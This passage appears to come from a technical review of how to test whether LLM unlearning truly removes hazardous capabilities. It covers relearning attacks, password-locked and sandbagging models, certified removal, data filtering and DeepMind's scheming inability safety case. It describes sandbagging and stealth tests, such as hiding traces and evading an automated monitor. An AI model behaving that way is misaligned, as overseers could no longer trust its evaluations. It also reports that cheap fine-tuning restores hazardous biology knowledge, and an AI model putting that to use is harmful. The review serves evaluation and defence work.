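In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge and saved eight snapshots of the model during each run. Including one model published by other researchers, they had 65 models, and they tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five attacks searched for prompts, and six were "tampering" attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activity. Three of the tampering attacks were forms of fine-tuning.

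The table gives the accuracy of each method's best snapshot on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows how well the unlearned model writes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
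| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Someone who tested these models only with prompts would have thought that most of the methods worked. RR, for example, gained two points under the best prompt attack and 40 under the best tampering attack. No fine-tuning run took more than 16 steps or used more than 128 examples, and a single step raised the scores of six of the eight methods by over 25 points. TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning, but its models wrote so badly that Che and colleagues gave this result little weight.

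Che and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning reveals anything about a model that outsiders can only prompt. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 against a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate cautiously what future prompts might recover.

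Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text recovered less, but its results correlated with those of the prompt attacks. Che and colleagues used the results of four other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompting. The correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks.

These patterns come from one collection of 65 models. All descend from the same original model, and most are snapshots from eight training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. The theory also does not guarantee that fine-tuning will recover every capability that a prompt can elicit.

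### Does fine-tuning reveal the capability or teach it?

Fine-tuning can teach a model new information, so a higher score afterwards might mean only that the model has learned something new. Feng and colleagues raised this objection and tested it with Phi-1.5, which had nothing to relearn because it predates the TOFU dataset. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each, then fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others.

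The authors are invented and unrelated, so learning about some should not help with the rest, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Feng and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains spurious correlations, patterns that let a model do well without knowing the facts. If an unlearned model had improved as much, researchers might well have reported that its knowledge had come back.

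They also found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. The scoring method also affected the results, as it had with prompts. Fine-tuned models regained their original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when scored by answer letters but not when scored by written answers, and the shortfall was largest for models unlearned with NPO. An evaluation can therefore make unlearning look worse or better than it is.

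Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. The test has about 1,300 questions, so the model answered roughly 420 more correctly, and five examples can't contain that many answers. They could teach a test-taking trick, but always choosing the longest option scores only 46%. Most of the missing knowledge was probably still in the weights.

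### The same fine-tuning on an oracle model

The way to settle the matter is to give the oracle model the same fine-tuning. Let a_M(c) be the highest held-out accuracy that model M can reach with training that costs at most c, where the cost may be counted in examples, steps or computing time. Claim 3 then says that, for every c and some small tolerance ε,

a_U(c) ≤ a_R(c) + ε.

If fine-tuning only teaches, the curves for U and R will be about the same. If U's curve rises earlier, something already in its weights helped it learn faster. The comparison has to cover the whole curve, because two models that both reach 90% after 500 steps may have been far apart after 50. Lee and colleagues compared the models this way, so the objection doesn't affect their result. Their fine-tuning certainly taught R some Korean, but U learned it faster from the same data.

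Feng and colleagues use Phi-1.5 as an oracle. Its improvement shows how much of an unlearned model's improvement on the same questions could have come from the fine-tuning alone.

Testers without an oracle can sometimes ask for facts that the fine-tuning data couldn't have supplied. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) removed ten TOFU authors from a version of Llama 2, then tried to recover their full names by fine-tuning on harmless data. One dataset contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, phrased in the same way as the questions about the forgotten ones.

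Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about strangers restored the forgotten names far more often than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. With one unlearning method, the questions about strangers needed only a few updates, while those about the same authors recovered nothing even after many steps. An answer counted only if it contained the author's exact full name. A model can learn the form "The author's full name is …" from other people's names, but not that one particular author is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The name must have stayed in the weights, and the fine-tuning restored the model's tendency to answer that kind of question.

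An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that fine-tuning on data about a related topic restores forgotten knowledge best. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's related datasets were larger, so models trained on them for longer. With equal training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even "lorem ipsum" filler text restored knowledge about as well as text about Harry Potter. They also found that unlearning was more resistant to harmless fine-tuning if the developer first rewrote the forget-set questions in many forms.

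Skills such as multiplication have no equivalent of the exact name, because an oracle can learn the general method from a few hundred problems and apply it to new ones. Testers therefore have to compare the oracle's learning curve with U's.

### Methods that hold out longer

Some recent methods come closer to the oracle. In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a training algorithm that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole during unlearning, whereas the usual algorithms scale the change to each weight separately. They removed a tenth of TOFU from a model, fine-tuned it on a tenth of what they had removed, and measured how much of an answer the model had to be given before it could produce the rest.

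They gave an oracle the same fine-tuning, and it stayed poor at completing the answers. Spectral updates reduced recovery for all three unlearning methods they tried, and with NPO the model stayed close to the oracle. Claim 3 predicts this pattern, although they observed it with only one dataset and one attack.

The result can depend on the attack used. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports relearning tests on TOFU with various training algorithms and kinds of data, again with an oracle for comparison. Under one algorithm no model recovered anything, and under another every model lost its general abilities, so the researchers could learn nothing about unlearning from either. Among the attacks that worked, access to the forgotten examples made a large difference. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models from several well-known unlearning methods on hazardous biology and found that no method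 prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters, because a method can look robust after a few examples and fail after slightly more. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports an example involving a propensity rather than a capability. After fine-tuning on ten examples, one hardened model showed the unwanted behaviour in only 2.2% of held-out tests in one run and 3.3% in another. After 25 examples, the figure was 88.3%.

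McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, developed a method called K-FADE that aims to change a model's other behaviour as little as possible. Each step changes the weights θ to

θ + η G⁻¹∇L,

where L is the loss on the forget set, η is the step size, and G measures how strongly each change in the weights would affect the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by the inverse of G favours changes that raise the loss on the forget set and leave other outputs nearly alone. The method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.3% to 30.1%. It disturbed the model's answers to unrelated instructions about half as much as RMU did.

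This precision didn't make the removal last. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on biology papers, nearly all of the lost performance had returned. K-FADE did resist harmless fine-tuning best, as training on Wikipedia text restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores, while the K-FADE model recovered less. On TOFU, K-FADE's outputs were almost indistinguishable from a retrained model's under a standard statistical test. McKinney and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attacks only on the WMDP models, so their results don't show whether that close match would have survived fine-tuning.

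K-FADE could also be used when a company lets customers fine-tune its model without releasing the weights. The company can save the change that unlearning made to the weights and add it again after each customer's fine-tuning. Adding it again lowered the WMDP-Bio score even for models trained directly on the forget set, and worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. This method offers no protection once the weights are public.

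### Resistance in models that no longer work

A model may fail to relearn a capability only because unlearning has badly damaged the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same limited amount of fine-tuning and measured how much accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity they recovered.

| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy recovered, in percentage points |
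|---|---|---|
| Almost none | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large on the target subject, small on general text | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Severe damage to general text as well | GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 0 to 1.2 |

The last column alone is not enough to judge robustness. The first and third groups look the most robust there, but the models in the first group had never lost the knowledge, so there was nothing to recover. Those in the third scored no better than guessing on the target subject and had become far worse at predicting ordinary text. TAR's good result in the benchmark by Che and colleagues probably has the same explanation.

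To tell these cases apart, Ataee and Triantafillou estimated how sensitive the loss is to each weight by averaging the squared loss gradient over a set of texts. They measured how much unlearning changed these averages. Across the eleven models, larger changes on the forget set were associated with more recovery (a rank correlation of 0.65). Eleven models are too few to make this a reliable predictor, but the result suggests that a large internal change is not a sign of lasting removal.

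Tests of relearning therefore need to report accuracy before fine-tuning, accuracy afterwards, and performance on unrelated tasks. It also helps to compare methods from the same starting accuracy, since a model that begins at 45% has less to regain than one that begins at 25%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves the models at every stage of unlearning and compares pairs with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set. Its method, MCU, still led to less recovery, so MCU's advantage didn't come from a different starting score.

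### Capabilities that testers know are there

All these experiments leave some doubt about what the unlearned model still contained. Password-locked models remove that doubt because researchers can enter the password and see the full capability, so they can measure how often fine-tuning recovers a capability they know is present.

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned such models without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest this is because a one-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

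Training on demonstrations from one easily recognised group of problems also restored performance on others, and fine-tuning could unlock capabilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. When testers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, still recovered most of the performance in many cases, though it needed reasonable examples to start from.

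Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations, written by the weaker model Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but did not restore their full performance, however many demonstrations were used. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, even good demonstrations left the locked model well short of its full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which had made the model better at the task than imitating the demonstrations could. This is a problem for tests of very capable models, because these models may have skills that people lack and so cannot demonstrate.

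Fine-tuning also failed to reveal a hidden capability in some later experiments. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports results for password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models, both of which underperform by design. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could.) O'Brien and colleagues also tested some circuit-broken models. The table compares a prompt containing five worked examples with the better of two kinds of fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

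| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| Password-locked, chat version | 51.4% | 21.5% |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 26.8% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, chat version | 28.1% | 34.0% |

For the password-locked models, an ordinary prompt recovered much more of the capability than fine-tuning did. Che and colleagues found the reverse in 64 of their 65 models, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning gives an upper limit on what prompts can recover. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. The 39.2% figure had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so a tester who fine-tuned the model only once could easily have missed the capability.

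Methods that directly change a model's internal activity also work on some locks and fail on others. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the earlier study *The Elicitation Game* found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities but these methods could not. Reference-grafting, a newer method of this kind, matched fine-tuning on password-locked models but recovered nothing from circuit-broken ones.

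Testers who find nothing therefore need to check that their method can find a hidden capability, by trying it on a model of similar size with the same capability locked inside it. If the method fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model is very weak evidence that the capability is gone. Testers also need to try the method on models that lack the capability, because fine-tuning can improve those as well, as it improved Phi-1.5 on TOFU. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a trial that could measure both missed capabilities and false alarms. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform, one on many tasks and the other on only a few. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tasks.

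## Which removal methods support a stronger claim?

Relearning tests cover only the attacks tried. A developer can make a claim about all attacks by basing it on how the weights were produced rather than on how the model behaves.

### Equal chances of the same weights

Training is partly random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples differ from run to run. Let W_U be the weights that result from training on everything and then unlearning, and W_R the weights that result from training without the unwanted material. Suppose that both procedures are equally likely to produce any given weights. Then for every collection T of possible weights,

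P(W_U ∈ T) = P(W_R ∈ T).

In that case no prompt, tool or fine-tuning run can separate the two procedures on average. The proof is short.

1. Take any process that starts from the weights and ends in success or failure. It might fine-tune the model on 10,000 multiplication problems, put it in a scaffold and give it a test.
2. If the process makes no random choices, the starting weights determine the result. Let T be the collection of weights from which it succeeds. Its chance of success is P(W_U ∈ T) in one case and P(W_R ∈ T) in the other, and these are equal.
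3. If the process does make random choices, step 2 holds for each way they could turn out, so it also holds for their average.

This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing two random quantities in the same way can't make their distributions easier to tell apart. Here the match is between the weights themselves. Matching outputs gave no such protection against fine-tuning, because the two-weight models at (0, 1) and (0, 3) have the same outputs but different weights. The protection holds only if the attacker starts from the weights alone, since somebody who kept a copy of the original model can use that instead.

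Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced an approximate version. A method achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every T,

P(W_U ∈ T) ≤ e^ε P(W_R ∈ T) + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. The factor e^ε limits how much likelier one procedure can make any result, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that factor fails. Retraining from scratch has ε = δ = 0. Since the condition covers every T, step 2 works as before, and the chance of a successful attack on the unlearned model is at most e^ε times the chance for the retrained one, plus δ. If an attack works on 2% of retrained models, ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ allow 2.2%, while ε = 3 allows 40%. Unlike the earlier bound for scaffolds, this one doesn't grow with the number of tokens in a run.

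The guarantee applies to the procedure, so it doesn't ensure that a particular U resembles a particular R. Models from two runs of the same training can relearn at somewhat different speeds, and so can models from two procedures with ε = 0.

### How far the proofs reach

Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. The loss has to be convex, and a penalty on large weights ensures that it has a single lowest point. To remove an example, they take one step

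w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where w* is the trained weights, Δ is the removed example's share of the gradient, and H measures the curvature of the loss on the remaining examples. For least-squares regression, this step lands exactly on the retrained weights. For logistic regression it only lands close to them.

A removal method can bring a model's weights close to those that retraining would produce and still leave evidence of the deleted data. If only one training example uses a certain feature, retraining without that example leaves the feature's weight at zero, so any leftover weight, however small, shows that the example was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide this difference.

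When examples are removed one after another, the bound on the error grows in proportion to their number, and so does ε if the noise stays the same. A guarantee with ε = 0.01 for one example becomes ε = 10 after a thousand, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. This is a serious problem for removing a capability, because thousands of documents may have taught it.

By 2026, the proofs were still far from covering whole language models. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives logistic and exponential regression with linear models as examples that meet all its assumptions. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the noise to the example being removed, but its full guarantee for noisy training covers only ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). *SoK* (2026),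 a survey, describes guarantees for non-convex models that developers fine-tune with added noise, but treats guarantees for large deep models in practical use as a goal not yet reached.

A proof also may not hold exactly for the file a developer releases, because proofs use exact numbers and computers round them. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) check the rounded weights and calculate an upper limit on their distance from the exact retrained weights. They applied this method to a linear layer on top of features from a frozen three-billion-parameter model.

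Such a certificate compares the layer with a retrained layer on the same features. If the frozen part learned from the unwanted material, both versions benefit from it. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, showed how much can remain in those lower layers. They made an image classifier "forget" one class by adjusting only its last layer, which took 6.2 seconds. On a standard test of whether an image had been in the training data, this model's result was closer to a retrained model's than the results of five other methods were. They then froze the lower layers of several unlearned models and trained new last layers on 2% of the data. The retrained model recognised the forgotten class at most 41% of the time, compared with more than 82% for models from three published unlearning methods.

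### The same weights from different data

An auditor who receives only the finished weights can't check how they were produced. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same weights, up to a small error at each step. Each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. Without changing the weights, a dishonest developer could edit the training record, replacing each batch that contained an unwanted example with a batch without it that gives almost the same step. The new record would show the model arising from permitted data.

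Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular one. Forging shows only that the weights are possible without the example. The (ε, δ) condition compares how *likely* two procedures are to produce given weights, so forging doesn't undermine it. But a developer who relies on such a guarantee has to provide evidence about the training process as well as the model.

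A model's training history matters less for a dangerous capability than for private data. A model that can write an exploit can do so regardless of what its training record contains. To forge a record that omits a whole subject, a developer would need permitted text whose gradients closely match those of the forbidden text at every step, and a model could then learn the subject from the permitted text anyway.

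### Leaving the material out

Filtering the training data satisfies the condition exactly for whatever the filter catches. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest language-model experiment described here, filtering data for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They first ran a quick check for documents containing at least two terms from a list. More than 90% of the corpus passed, leaving the rest for a small classifier to review. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 processors.

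O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The models resisted for more than ten times as long as those with safeguards added after training. Although this is a strong result when measured in steps, the attack costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) prices one full run at about $50 and estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

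Maiwald and colleagues found a similar price in their own experiments. They trained protein-sequence models with up to three billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing families brought the largest filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one for $47 to $79 of computing time. The computation required rose with model size, from at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters to at least 14 × 10¹⁸ at three billion.

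A document filter misses short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 1/7,000 of its training. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These fractions don't measure how much training an attacker would need to restore the capability, which the paper tested by fine-tuning. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model unlearned with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

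Filtering also requires a separate training run for each combination of capabilities that a developer wants to offer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding small modules to the network and directing most of what the network learns about a subject such as virology into one of them. Deleting that module leaves a model close to one that was never trained on virology. One training run replaced five, and the results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens in their fine-tuning attack, and they expect a larger attack to partly restore the capability even in filtered models.

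In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained on filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
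|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

By this measure, the larger DETER model was 20 times as hard to retrain as an oracle made by document filtering, which more than meets claim 3. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. On medical questions, the model's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

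Suppression also has a theoretical drawback. The suppression steps used the forbidden documents, so the DETER model's weights depend on them and the data-processing argument no longer applies. The only evidence that the model resists retraining comes from the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran.

### Copying into fresh weights

Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one, which slowed relearning in the experiments described earlier, can provide some of this protection after a model has learned the material. The fresh model, or student, learns from the unlearned model, U, only through the probabilities it copies. If U's probabilities exactly matched those of the oracle, R, on every text used, a student of U and a student of R would be equally likely to end up with any given set of weights, and any later attack would have the same results on both, on average.

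Real unlearned models don't match an oracle exactly, and any unwanted capability they still show can pass to the student. In the arithmetic experiment of Lee and colleagues, the model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. Distillation made this model harder to retrain, but the effect was smaller than for the model unlearned with MaxEnt, in which multiplication was better suppressed and other skills were better preserved.

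Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper method called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN,

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise of the kind used to start training, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts afresh. Distillation continues until the student regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the skills to be kept, or until it has gone through the training text once.

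Raising α made the removed capabilities harder to relearn but also lengthened the repair. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at α = 0.2, while multiplication and division needed about 0.55. At the strongest settings, models treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. For a large commercial model, 60% of a full training run would still be very expensive.

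The evidence is weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a model that Lee and colleagues hadn't trained themselves. On the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning under all seven kinds of fine-tuning attack they tested, but it lowered the average score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that UNDO did no better because they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training corpus.

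This test used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Multiplying the weights by 4/3 would reverse the shrinking, so that step removes no information, and any lasting loss must come from the distillation that follows. The argument for fresh weights doesn't cover this case, and the only support for it is experimental.

### What the oracle can still do

Even an exact match with the oracle shows only that a model is as safe as the oracle. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining removes particular documents but not the patterns a model can learn from the rest. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and still get a model that draws something very similar to him.

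Models can also infer facts that no single document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), language models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of numbers x and f(x), could write a definition of f and calculate its inverse. A filter that examines one document at a time would find nothing to remove in such data.

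The oracle also depends on where researchers draw the boundary of the removed subject. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared two filters for removing biology from Wikipedia. One removed only articles classified as biology, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Either filter produces a model that could be described as never having learned biology, but the model trained with the narrower filter has read far more related material. Anyone claiming equivalence to an oracle should therefore specify which filter defined it.

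Claim 3 is also limited by the oracle's weaknesses. It requires that restoring a capability cost as much as teaching it to the oracle, which cost under $80 for the largest protein model. An unlearned model could therefore meet the standard and still be cheap to retrain.

Researchers usually report how far a filtered model falls behind an unfiltered one. Anthropic, for example, measured this gap in pairs of models trained with and without harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several of the experiments above, the gap grew with model size, which is encouraging, but it can grow while both models improve. When Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the models trained without viral data also got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, improving 36% as much as those trained with it. A developer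 who uses an oracle as the standard therefore has to test the oracle itself for the dangerous capability, with the same prompts, tools and fine-tuning as any other model.

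## How do developers argue that a capability is absent, and do the arguments hold?

Developers of large models seldom have an oracle model or a proof about training, so they usually argue from tests. This argument is part of a safety case, which covers a specific use in a specific setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

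A safety case for an AI model can rest on an inability argument, in which the developer claims that causing harm Y requires capability X and that the model can't do X. *Safety Cases* (2024) distinguishes this from control and trustworthiness arguments with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or doesn't steal (trustworthiness). In *Safety Cases*, an inability argument is meant to hold even if the developer publishes the model's weights and removes every restriction.

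*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly suggests claiming that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". But it also gives refusal training as an example of this kind of argument. Evidence that a model refuses can't support such a claim, because it concerns propensity rather than capability.

### From test scores to safety

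Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can't break into a company's servers. Trying this on real servers would be dangerous, so testers use safer stand-ins called proxy tasks, such as spotting a login flaw in a list of technical details. The argument is a chain of implications:

can cause the harm → can do X → passes the proxy tasks after proper elicitation.

Developers argue that if a model fails the proxy tasks, it lacks the capability and so can't cause the harm that requires it. The argument is logically valid, but each step in building it relies on an assumption that the test scores don't establish.

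| Step | What the developer has to assume | Subject of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A red team (testers playing the attacker) lists ways to cause the harm | Neither attackers nor the model will find an important way that the team missed | Observers |
| The team chooses proxy tasks | Nothing in real use will supply what the model lacked in the tests | Contexts |
| The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on demonstrations | Fine-tuning would have brought the capability out | The testers' skill and the model's cooperation |
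| The developer releases the model | Later training, new scaffolds and other changes won't add the capability | Future contexts |

A developer who is 95% sure of each of these four assumptions can be sure of only about 80% that all of them hold.

*Safety Cases* calls fine-tuning on human demonstrations the gold standard for the third step, but lists several ways it can fail. The model might do the task by a method the demonstrations don't show, the examples might be too few or too similar, or the training might go wrong. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Ruling out resistance takes something like the cooperation that Mahran's theory requires.

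*Safety Cases* rates arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability as usable today and potentially strong enough to suffice on their own, but predicts that they will stop working as models improve. For example, a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. It concerned models used inside the company, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", and it had two premises:

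1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.

DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill to do the same.

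Sixteen tests supported the second premise. Five measured stealth. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and then remove the traces, and in another it had to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor missed it. The other eleven measured situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model noticed that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.

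The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the case when releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research, so they judged it by the standards for a release decision. Some of their criticisms, such as that it lacked a hazard log and numerical risk targets, would be harsh for a research paper. They praised DeepMind for setting out the argument unusually clearly, listing many of its weaknesses and publishing the tests.

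### Does severe harm require stealth?

Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents as evidence against the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

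The CrowdStrike case is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. Both cases were accidents, while DeepMind's argument was mainly about deliberate, hidden sabotage. They refute the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They are less direct evidence about scheming, although a scheming model could also cause damage through one bad change that passes review.

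The reviewers also object that a model's deployment context can reduce the abilities it needs. The model can learn about its deployment from a prompt, a memory file or an employee, without having to work it out itself. A scaffold can also chain together steps that each look harmless, so the model needs less stealth. Barrett and colleagues described the deployed system as eleven components, including the scaffold, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and said that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

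*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) found a similar gap in an argument that a model cannot scheme, which is one branch of a larger example, the RobotCorp case. The argument didn't prove that every route to harm requires stealth and awareness. The complete case addressed this by examining each route separately and adding controls.

### How much did the sixteen tests show?

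Barrett and colleagues weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if the model lacked the capability than if it had it. The odds that the capability is absent should be multiplied by this ratio. Suppose each failed awareness test doubles those odds. Eleven independent failures would multiply them by 2,048. But nine of the eleven tests checked for the same trick with configuration files, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests, which would multiply the odds by about 8.

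They gave no such numbers themselves, because they thought any estimate would be too subjective. Their verdicts were in words:

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the awareness that these tasks measure | Moderate |
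| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The tests gave reasonable support to claim 1, that the models did not show the capability, and much less support to any stronger claim. A model could fail the awareness tests because it gives up early or uses tools badly, rather than because it lacks awareness. It could also gain awareness over many sessions, but each test lasted only one. The reviewers found only two of the stealth tests really informative, those on removing traces and evading the monitor. In a third, on sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's choices 35–56% of the time without detection, which if anything counts against the claim.

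Sandbagging is an especially awkward problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model needs that awareness to recognise that it is being tested and fail on purpose. The tests can therefore show that awareness is absent only if the model doesn't have enough of it to fake the result. DeepMind had listed sandbagging among its caveats, but Barrett and colleagues found no argument that ruled it out.

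### The one-in-a-billion standard

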